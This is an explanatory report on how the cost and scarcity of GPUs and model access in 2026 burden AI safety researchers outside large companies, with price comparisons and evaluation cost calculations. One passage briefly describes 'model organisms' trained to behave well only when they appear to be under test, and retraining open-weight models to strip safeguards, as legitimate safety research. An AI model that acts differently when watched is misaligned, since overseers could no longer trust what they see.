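# How the scarcity and price of computing power burden academic, independent and small-lab AI safety researchers

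## What safety researchers use computing power for, and how they obtain it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that people can trust, keeping control of systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Much of this work consists of experiments on AI models, which require computing power, the processing capacity needed to train, run or study a model. The large AI companies have large amounts of it, while researchers elsewhere have to buy it, borrow it, apply for it or do without.

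### The researchers outside the large companies

Academics are professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who rely on university machines and research grants. Independent researchers have no employer to supply computing power and usually live on grants or savings. Small labs are research organizations with a few to a few dozen staff and no large computing cluster of their own. Some small labs, such as METR and Apollo Research, are third-party evaluators, which test models that other organizations build.

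A forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people do technical safety work, 90 of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Roughly 85% therefore work elsewhere, including 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The university groups listed mostly have between three and 15 people, while Apollo Research has 19 and METR has 31. These numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and two commenters suspected that the company figures were too low. A list of organizations will also miss many people who work alone.

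These researchers have far less computing equipment than AI companies do. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing (machines rented over the internet). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the specialized chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. The survey covered academic AI researchers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety groups.

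### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A modern AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Pre-training sets the weights by exposing the model to huge amounts of data. This stage uses the most computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model by training it further on a smaller body of data. Inference is running the model on an input to produce an output.

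The usual unit of rental is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Eight GPUs running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. How much computing a GPU-hour provides depends heavily on the chip. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a study of how the order of training data affects small language models, reports that training its smallest model takes 320 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, and 860 on the 2080 Ti, an older card made for gaming.

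Companies that run models for paying customers charge by the token instead. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the price usually differs between the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which here means paid remote access to a model that stays on its owner's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. The difference matters for safety work because a researcher can query a closed model through an API but cannot look inside it. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability, so a researcher who needs the weights usually studies a slightly less capable model.

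### What different kinds of safety work demand

Theory needs almost nothing. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, study goal-directed systems mathematically, and an ordinary computer is enough for most of them.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its inner workings, needs an open-weight model and a GPU, and the main constraint is the GPU's memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single 24-gigabyte card. Light experiments on such models are cheap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the written reasoning that models give for their answers, ran three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion weights on one 24-gigabyte card, using about 5 to 10 GPU-hours in total, and used paid APIs for three closed models. The study only ran the models, but interpretability work on models of the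 same size needs the same class of hardware, often for longer.

The computing power needed to study a model depends on the model's size. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), rank the analysis of pre-trained models as more demanding than fine-tuning, because analysing a large model may need GPUs on the scale of those that trained it. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each needs 800 gigabytes for the weights alone, which is the full memory of ten 80-gigabyte A100s. Researchers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, but they are then studying a slightly different model.

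Safety researchers also fine-tune models to show a chosen flaw. A researcher might train a small model to behave well only when it appears to be under test, then check whether a detection method catches it. Such a model is called a "model organism", after the mice and flies used in biology. Other researchers retrain open-weight models for harmful purposes to find out how easily the safeguards can be removed, work that Casper and colleagues list among their priorities. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, since the GPU has to hold corrections to the weights as well as the weights, and researchers usually repeat the process with different data and settings. Smaller models can still be fine-tuned on one machine, and Gil and Jha found that academics often do this on individual computers.

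Agent evaluations of the newest models take more computing power. In these evaluations, a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the task, and the model rereads the whole record before it acts again. After *n* steps it has read 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which is 55,000 tokens for a task of 10 steps and about 5 million, roughly ninety times as many, for a task of 100. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, and agents can shorten their own records, so real bills tend to grow more slowly. Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators have to run each task several times, and they have to repeat the evaluation when a new model comes out.

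Gil and Jha, whose workshop met in May 2024, called questioning an existing model "generally the least expensive operation" and ranked agents near the cheap end too. That ranking came before the sharp rise in the use of agents, which Casper and colleagues date to 2025, and it no longer holds for an evaluator who runs long tasks on the most expensive models.

Training from scratch generally demands the most. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* gives these figures for A100 chips:

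| Size of model (weights) | GPU-hours to train once |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 320 |
| 70 million | 530 |
| 410 million | 2,730 |
| 1 billion | 5,700 |

A researcher with four A100s would need about 59 days of nonstop computing to train the largest of these, even if the work divided perfectly among the chips. That model would still have only about an eighth as many weights as the models that *Critical or Compliant?* ran in an afternoon of GPU time. Even so, safety researchers have a reason to train models. Casper and colleagues describe filtering training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release, and a clean test of filtering needs at least two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

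This order is rough, since a big agent evaluation can easily cost more than training a tiny model, but published work supports placing pre-training at the top. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Papers on pre-training, which made up only 13.3% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than papers on later training or inference. The median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, so a few very large projects account for much of the hardware.

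That median probably understates what projects consume. Only about one paper in six gave its number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors and found that 65 of 140 had used more GPUs than their papers indicated, in part for experiments left out of the papers. Gil and Jha write that in AI research generally, a researcher runs every kind of experiment many times to find settings and fix errors before the run that gets published.

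### Ways to obtain computing power

Gil and Jha list six ways academics get computing power. A seventh is donated credits, a prepaid allowance that the holder can spend with only one provider.

| Route | What the user pays | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owned machines | Purchase price, electricity and upkeep | Run anything that fits on the hardware, at any hour |
| University cluster | Often no money; hours from a fixed allotment | Run jobs on shared GPUs when a turn comes up |
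| National allocation | The work of an application | Use public supercomputers up to a granted limit |
| Cloud rental | A price per GPU-hour | Run and alter open-weight models on machines that someone else maintains |
| Paid API | A price per token | Question the newest closed models, and fine-tune some of them, without seeing the weights |
| Donated credits | Nothing, until they run out | Use whatever that one provider offers |
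| Job or collaboration at a company | Time, and some freedom over topic and publication | Use the company's cluster and sometimes its internal models |

Research groups that own their machines do not have to request time on them, but someone has to maintain them. In many university groups, a graduate student does this work. According to Gil and Jha, these students deal with failing machines and software upgrades that researchers in industry do not have to handle. A campus cluster typically has a few hundred data-center GPUs for the whole institution, and researchers can face significant delays in using it.

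In the United States, the NSF's ACCESS program gives researchers time on national computing systems, with quick approval for small requests and competitive review for large ones. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Allen and Taufer note that use remains concentrated, with researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities making up about 71% of users of the national resources between 2014 and 2023. The current award funding ACCESS ends in 2027, and NAIRR's new operations center is still planning a permanent version of the program.

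Cloud rental suits a project that needs many GPUs briefly. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) lists its advantages as having no capital costs and leaving maintenance to the provider. It also describes new arrangements that let researchers use commercial APIs directly through their grants from the NSF and the US Department of Energy. The access researchers get to a model depends on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reported that, in July 2025, OpenAI sold a form of fine-tuning through its API, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published the weights of their best models, and Google and xAI had published weights only for less capable models.

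Free computing time can still cost researchers money. A commenter on an older forum post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, described a Google program that gave researchers time on the company's own AI chips but left them to pay for the associated cloud services. The commenter said that people who could not find $500 a month went without chip time worth more than $50,000 a month. This is one person's recollection, and the program's terms may have changed since.

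Researchers can get the most computing power by working inside a company, where Gil and Jha estimate that they have access to anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. However, they cannot always publish the results. Safety researchers have a few such routes, including Anthropic's fellows program. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a small safety lab, but most researchers can hardly plan on an arrangement made for one outsider.

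### Price, availability and other costs

The price of computing power is what a user pays for a GPU-hour or a million tokens. Availability is whether the user can get them at that price when the work needs them. A lab that can pay may find that a provider has no GPUs to rent, or rents them only in large blocks. Providers then allocate capacity by queue, quota or minimum order, which economists call rationing. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 31 October 2026, treats steep price increases and the outright loss of access as separate dangers for projects that rent. Foresight argues that researchers should own their machines, and its call gives no price data, but the distinction is sound because a grant that covers a higher price does not help a lab that cannot get the machines.

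Renting computing power does not give researchers access to the weights of a closed model. *Model access for third-parties*, another forum post, warns of a widening gap between what company employees and outside safety researchers can use. OpenAI acknowledges that work requiring the most advanced models and significant computing power "is often difficult for independent researchers to explore".

Researchers also give up more than money for computing power. They write applications, many of which fail, and they repair servers, wait for results and accept conditions on what they may study or publish. Allen and Taufer say of research funding that the scarce resource "is not only money; it is time", and the same is true of computing power. The full burden includes the money paid, the time spent waiting and the value lost when results arrive too late to be useful. A doctoral student using a free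 campus cluster can therefore bear a greater burden than a colleague who pays for a rented machine and has the answer the same evening.

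## How a shortage of computing power reaches small buyers

Computing power is scarce when buyers want more of it at the going price than sellers can supply, which can happen even while the number of chips grows quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips, power and cooling in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*. Demand grew faster than companies could turn that money into working machines. *The AI industry is running out of compute*, an April 2026 article in The Decoder that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributed the shortage to AI agents. Customers of OpenAI's API used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Journal that hardware takes a long time to arrive,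 data centers are slow to build, and other buyers have already claimed the electric power available through 2026.

When customers want more GPUs than a cloud company has, the company can raise its price until enough of them give up, or keep the price lower and ration the GPUs. In 2026, cloud companies both raised prices and rationed GPUs.

### Rental prices in 2026

News reports on GPU prices mix several kinds of price. An on-demand price is the rate a provider lists for customers who rent by the hour and can stop at any time. A contract price is for customers who commit for longer, often a year or more. A spot price, in most of these reports, is the current rate for a short rental without a commitment, and an interruptible price is the rate for a machine that the provider can take back. Some price indexes track advertised rates and others track completed deals, and these can differ widely.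 In mid-October 2026, an index of deals at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) put Nvidia's H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised rate was $3.53, across 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The sources agree best on the rental price of the H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices, put it at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by early August, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). By autumn the contract price had risen 60% in a year, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power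 is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. A 60% rise from $1.70 gives about $2.72, very close to October's index of completed deals.

In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the autumn's most widely quoted figures, which came from Ornn Data, another price tracker. According to Asianet Newsable, rental prices since January had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation chip) and 35% for the H100. a16z also compared prices with a straight-line depreciation model, which assumes that a GPU loses value evenly over six years, and found them 9% to 143% above the model's values. This comparison measures how well GPUs have held their value, which matters to the investors who own them, rather than how much renters' bills have risen.

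Some reports confused price rises with depreciation gaps. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave price rises since 1 January of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. The H200 and A100 figures match the depreciation gaps exactly, so the article almost certainly printed the gaps as price rises. The 35% figure for the H100 also fits the other evidence better than 54%, because a 35% rise from Silicon Data's January price gives roughly $2.70.

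Accounts of early 2026 differ as well. According to the same Russian article, Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell about 23% from their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract price for the H100 rose nearly 40% between October and March. Both can be right, since demand for short rentals can be weak while demand for capacity guaranteed for a year is strong. The dip was brief. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, dated the low point in spot prices to February. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, put Ornn's B200 price at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April.

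Trackers disagree about the price of the B200, and the available figures don't show which is right. Silicon Data put it just under $5 in January and between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, a modest rise. Ornn's spot price reached $8.77 on 20 October, according to Tunguz in *How Large is the AI Circle?*. If that was a 120% rise since January, the January price was about $4, and the early March price of $2.31 was more than 40% lower, a much deeper dip than 23%. A lab budgeting for the newest chips would do better to ask for a quote than to rely on any of these series.

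S&P Global Energy has launched more standardized daily assessments of US GPU rental prices under its Platts brand, which has long published reference prices for commodities such as natural gas. It also scheduled a weekly market report from 4 December 2026. The 16 assessments cover four Nvidia chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300), with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible service, in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million output tokens. Platts sells the assessments to subscribers, so small labs will probably see them mostly second-hand.

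### One machine for 30 days

Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, which relied on a customer notice that users had reposted online, the H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 per GPU-hour, the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. Suppose a lab rents a machine with eight H100s for 30 days:

- 8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 5,760 GPU-hours
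- At the old price, 5,760 × $3.85 = $22,176
- At the new price, 5,760 × $4.50 = $25,920

The difference is $3,744, or about 17%. A lab with exactly $22,176 in grant money for the rental can now buy 4,928 GPU-hours, so it has to switch the machine off a little over four days early and may have to drop an experiment. A full month's rental provides about as many GPU-hours as it took to train a model with 1 billion weights once in the curriculum-learning study described earlier, although that study used the slower A100.

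Nebius was not alone. Westenberg reports that Lambda and Runpod, two other GPU rental companies, also raised their listed prices, and that Amazon's cloud business raised its price for Capacity Blocks, which customers reserve in advance for a set period, from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October. The same 30 days cost very different amounts depending on the kind of price:

| H100 price, October 2026 | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for 30 days |
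|---|---|---|
| Index of completed neocloud deals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $15,782 |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $20,333 |
| Nebius, on demand (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $25,920 |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks (Westenberg) | $5.97 | $34,387 |

A lab without a contract is more likely to pay the advertised rates than the $2.74, which may include deals that larger customers negotiated. The table also leaves out storage and other charges. Nebius also raised its rates for machines without GPUs, which some labs use to prepare data, by 25% for processor time and about 41% for memory.

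### Who feels a price rise first

When prices change, on-demand customers pay the new rate immediately, while customers with fixed-price contracts keep paying the old rate until their contracts end. In August, customers who had signed fixed-price contracts over the previous two years were paying less than the spot price, 聯合新聞網 reported, and cloud companies could charge them more once those contracts expired.

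The delayed increase can be large. In June, Tuhin Srivastava, the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, said his suppliers had told him that B200 leases would cost about 94% more when they came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models, had leased several hundred Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) for six months at $2.80 an hour. When it tried to buy more capacity, some sales representatives did not respond at first, then quoted much higher prices and demanded a three-year commitment. Krea eventually signed at a price 32% higher, which works out to about $3.70 an hour, according to Digital Today.

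Small safety labs are probably more exposed than these startups because their work tends to come in bursts, which makes long contracts a poor fit. A one-year contract for the eight-H100 machine, at $2.72 per GPU per hour, would cost about $190,600. At Nebius's October price, the same machine costs $36 an hour on demand, so the contract is cheaper only if the lab would otherwise rent the machine for more than about 220 days of the year. A lab that needs it for two months pays far less in total on demand, but at a much higher hourly rate, and is exposed to any price increases. Rental prices don't directly affect many academics because they use campus machines, and most academics in the 2024 survey mentioned earlier had no cloud budget.

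### Minimum orders, long contracts and lost quotas

Much of other outlets' coverage of rationing in the spring of 2026 appears to be based on one article, *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers*, by Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo at The Information. They reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and their biggest customers, and that smaller firms were scrambling for what remained at higher prices. Startups backed by some of the best-known venture capital firms were among those struggling.

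Exame reported that Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent the most on its cloud, and could revoke a customer's access if the servers sat idle for a few hours. The minimum rental comes to 8.76 million GPU-hours, or about $32 million at Krea's renewed price, which is more than most small research organizations could spend in total. The idle rule suits researchers much less than companies that serve users around the clock, because someone exploring the inside of a model may run an experiment for an hour and spend the afternoon working out what the result means.

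Other providers asked for longer commitments. According to The Decoder, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by more than 20% toward the end of 2025 and then began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. The Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times describes multi-year contracts with up to 30% due in advance, and providers who sometimes ask a startup to find a guarantor. On the one-year contract in the example above, a 30% advance would be about $57,000. A doctoral student cannot sign such a contract, and a lab with a one-year grant would be promising money it does not have.

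One reason a provider would turn away small customers instead of charging them more is how it finances its machines. In July, Nebius secured about $775 million in debt backed by its GPUs and its customers' contracted payments. A lender can count on revenue from a long contract, but a lab that rents one machine for a month offers no comparable assurance. Large orders are also cheaper to sell and manage. A provider may reasonably accept a somewhat lower price from a customer who will fill a data center for years.

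Small buyers can still rent some computing power despite rationing. Nebius still rents by the hour, and 34 providers advertised H100 rates in mid-October, although an advertised rate doesn't guarantee that a machine is free. The shortage seems to be worst for mid-sized projects. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 a startup backed by Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. The run would have used about 173,000 GPU-hours, which was too large to assemble easily from hourly rentals, and it was too short for a provider that wanted a year's commitment. Y Combinator has since set up a cluster for its own companies. Most safety experiments are far smaller, so a typical lab is more likely to run into higher prices than to find no machine at all. But a group that wanted to pre-train several mid-sized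 models could have the same trouble finding a contract.

Hindustan Times also found that startups were signing with providers that had weak infrastructure or poor security because they could find nothing better. Poor security is a serious risk for safety researchers who work with harmful fine-tuned models or confidential test questions, and an hourly price does not reflect it.

Companies that sell access to models also ration it. In April 2026, GitHub introduced new limits on its AI coding assistant, Copilot, and users who hit them had to wait or switch to another model. Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, and Anthropic adjusted its session limits. Service was also less reliable. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's API was up 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to almost 23 hours of outages, compared with about 13 minutes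 at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve. For an evaluator running an agent through a long task, an outage can mean starting again and paying for the tokens twice.

Almost all of this evidence comes from venture-backed startups. Safety labs have less money and bargaining power, so rationing would be worse for them, but they usually need fewer GPUs, so it would also be easier to avoid. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a survey of the labs.

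### Idle GPUs and new supply

The shortage may be overstated. A report by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, found that 95% of the GPU capacity that thousands of organizations had set aside was idle, according to Exame. In a TechRadar opinion article, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, Sherman (2026) presented these idle chips as an obstacle to startups that could not get any. If the figure is even roughly right, a great deal of computing power is going unused.

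A small lab cannot necessarily get this idle capacity, because a company that has paid for a GPU may leave it unused and not offer it to anyone else. Exame attributed the idle capacity to companies buying more than they needed because they feared losing access later, which makes it partly a result of the shortage. Cast AI also has a commercial interest in finding waste, and a low average rate of use does not show how many whole machines an owner could lend out for a month. Still, the objection has some merit, because hoarding makes a shortage worse than supply alone would make it, and the hoarded capacity can return to the market quickly if buyers stop expecting trouble.

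The shortage has started to ease in places. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented servers. A month earlier, however, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that rent capacity and resell it were finding it harder to get enough for their customers. Small buyers often rent from these resellers, so the improvement had not yet reached every part of the market.

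The largest reported price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its AI data centers. In late November, SemiAnalysis reported that the company had cut its price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12 (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic reportedly would not keep renting, at around $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027. Ornn's price for completed H200 deals was $6.53 at the time.

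New Street Research, an investment research firm, saw SpaceX's Blackwell price cut as only bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, not as a collapse, CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reported. The available figures fit that view. Dwarkesh put Google's payments to SpaceX at $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11 per GPU-hour. The reduced price was still higher than Nebius's October list prices for the B200 and B300, so a small lab would have had little reason to switch to SpaceX.

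More computing power may become available. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, expected US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free capacity for other renters in the short term. CafeF reported that US restrictions on shipping advanced chips had already left a surplus in some markets. An earlier shortage, in 2023, eased, and by January 2026 an hour on an H100 cost less than $2.

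Forecasts have a poor record in both directions. Before late 2025 most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, but by spring customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Bank of America's analysts, whom The Decoder cited in April, expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029, but within eight months companies were trying to give servers back. The cuts of November make a long, uninterrupted shortage less likely than it looked in the spring. Even a short shortage can harm a researcher, though. At the prices Silicon Data recorded, a dollar from a one-year grant awarded in January 2026 bought about a third less time on H100s by early August, and lower prices in 2027 would come too late to help.

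## What it costs to test a current AI system

Researchers who test the newest closed models usually pay by the token, so GPU rental prices in 2026 affect them only indirectly, through the prices that AI companies charge for access. The bill depends mostly on how the test is designed. In an agent evaluation, the cost rises with the number of tasks, attempts per task, steps per attempt and tokens per step, and with the price per token. Many evaluators also pay to use a second model to grade the results.

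### How the bill adds up

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

cost = (tasks × attempts × steps × tokens per step × price per token) + grading

The number of tokens per step is an average because the record that the model rereads keeps growing. The price per token differs for new text, text that the model has recently processed (cached text) and text that it writes. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace faults in time-series data, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of new text, $0.50 for cached text and $30 for written text.

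Take the earlier example of a 100-step task in which each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and suppose the model writes 300 of them. One attempt with GPT-5.5 then costs:

- New text: 100,000 tokens × $5 per million = $0.50
- Cached text: 4.95 million tokens × $0.50 per million = $2.48
- Written text: 30,000 tokens × $30 per million = $0.90

One attempt at one task costs $3.88 in total, or $26.15 without the discount for cached text. Testing a model on 50 such tasks costs about $194 with one attempt per task and $1,550 with eight. Some providers also charge for storing the text, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, notes that these fees and discounts make up a substantial part of the final cost.

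The cost of an attempt depends heavily on the model and the length of the task. A 100-step attempt costs $3.88 with GPT-5.5, but would cost about $0.36 with MiniMax M2.7, one of the cheapest models that *TraceBench* lists. Doubling the length to 200 steps more than triples the cost with GPT-5.5, to $12.75.

Grading can cost about as much as running the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well agents plan experiments. Running ten agents cost about $50, and having two strong models grade 400 of the resulting records cost about $40, not counting later rounds. Written reports and research projects need more grading than tasks that a short program can check.

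Building a test also costs money. Constructing the 144 cases in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, cost about $1,611 in model calls, while running Claude Opus 5 on all of them cost $261. The $1,611 covers only the 48 starting topics that the researchers kept out of 240 candidates, so they probably spent several times that amount in total.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

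The most detailed public accounts of these costs come from a project at Princeton and other universities. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. They wrote software that cut the testing time from weeks to hours by spreading the work across hundreds of rented virtual machines. The software also recorded every call to a model and its cost.

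Costs vary widely around the average. Running one agent on all of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half the combined cost of everything else on the leaderboard.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later worked out the cost of each pass, meaning one agent's run through all the tasks in one benchmark:

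| Benchmark | Tasks | Median pass | Most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
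| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The median passes add up to about $800, which many small labs could afford for one agent. The most expensive passes cost four to twenty times the medians. A lab's bill therefore depends heavily on whether it needs to test the most expensive model at its most expensive settings, as safety testers often do when they want to know the most a model can do.

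Ndzomga's total for 242 passes is about $46,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article from the EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group, mistakenly calls this figure an independent reproduction of the $40,000. Ndzomga took the costs from the same leaderboard after Kapoor and colleagues had added more runs, and attributes the higher total to those runs.

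Part of the spread comes from the scaffold, the instructions, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent. On Online Mind2Web, the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42% of the tasks, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40%. Because the models also differed, these results don't show how much of the gap came from the scaffold. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with a general-purpose scaffold and with one written for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 cases, but it usually solved fewer tasks.

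Paying for more reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting scored the same or lower. But a tester can't know in advance which settings will matter, and a test at a cheap setting may miss something the model could do at a better one.

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had paid for after finding that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the test. They also found that providers sometimes replaced the model behind an existing name without notice, so a tester who wants to add a comparison a few months later may have to rerun the earlier tests first.

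### What repetition adds

The leaderboard's $40,000 mostly paid for one attempt at each task, and a single attempt can mislead. The Hugging Face article describes an agent that scored 60% on the original TAU-bench in a single run, but only 25% when it had to succeed at each task in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only about 1.7% of them (0.6⁸). The 25% score suggests that the agent could solve some tasks reliably and solved others by luck, and one run cannot distinguish the two.

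Repetition multiplies every part of the bill. Eight runs of the full leaderboard would cost 8 × $40,000 = $320,000. The article also gives costs for tests in which agents do machine-learning research, some of which need rented GPUs as well as tokens:

| Test | What one pass involves | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven research tasks, up to 8 hours each on one to six H100s | $140–$840 for GPUs alone | $1,120–$6,720 |
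| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each on one GPU | About $5,500 | About $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 | About $76,000 |

RE-Bench matters especially to safety researchers because METR built it to measure how well AI systems can do AI research. The article's assumed price was $2.50 per H100-hour, but at the $4.50 that Nebius charged in October, one pass would cost between $252 and $1,512, excluding tokens. In PaperBench, grading alone costs $1,320 with a small model as the judge and would cost about $16,600 with OpenAI's larger o1 model, twice the cost of the agent's own work.

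Not every test needs eight repeats. *OSWorld-Pro* ran each model once, as the original OSWorld did, and suggests two reasons for doing so. A run can cost thousands of dollars, and luck tends to average out over more than 300 tasks. That is reasonable for an average score. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a way to choose the number of repeats. Testers run a pilot of 100 questions, ten times each, and measure how much a model's score on the same question varies between runs and how much its average score varies between questions. Once the first number, divided by the number of repeats, is far smaller than the second, further repeats add little. For example, if a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, repeats add no information. But a pilot of 1,000 attempts is cheap only for short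 questions. At $3.88 an attempt, it would cost almost $3,900, more than many complete evaluations.

Safety testers often have to look for rare behavior, which can take many attempts to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of its attempts at a task. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of it never appearing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At $3.88 each, those attempts cost about $1,160 for a single task.

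### Falling prices for the same performance

These costs might be temporary. AI companies keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, so a test that is too expensive this year could be affordable next year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly this happens. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted a trend that held the score constant, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

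| Benchmark | Price of the same score falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
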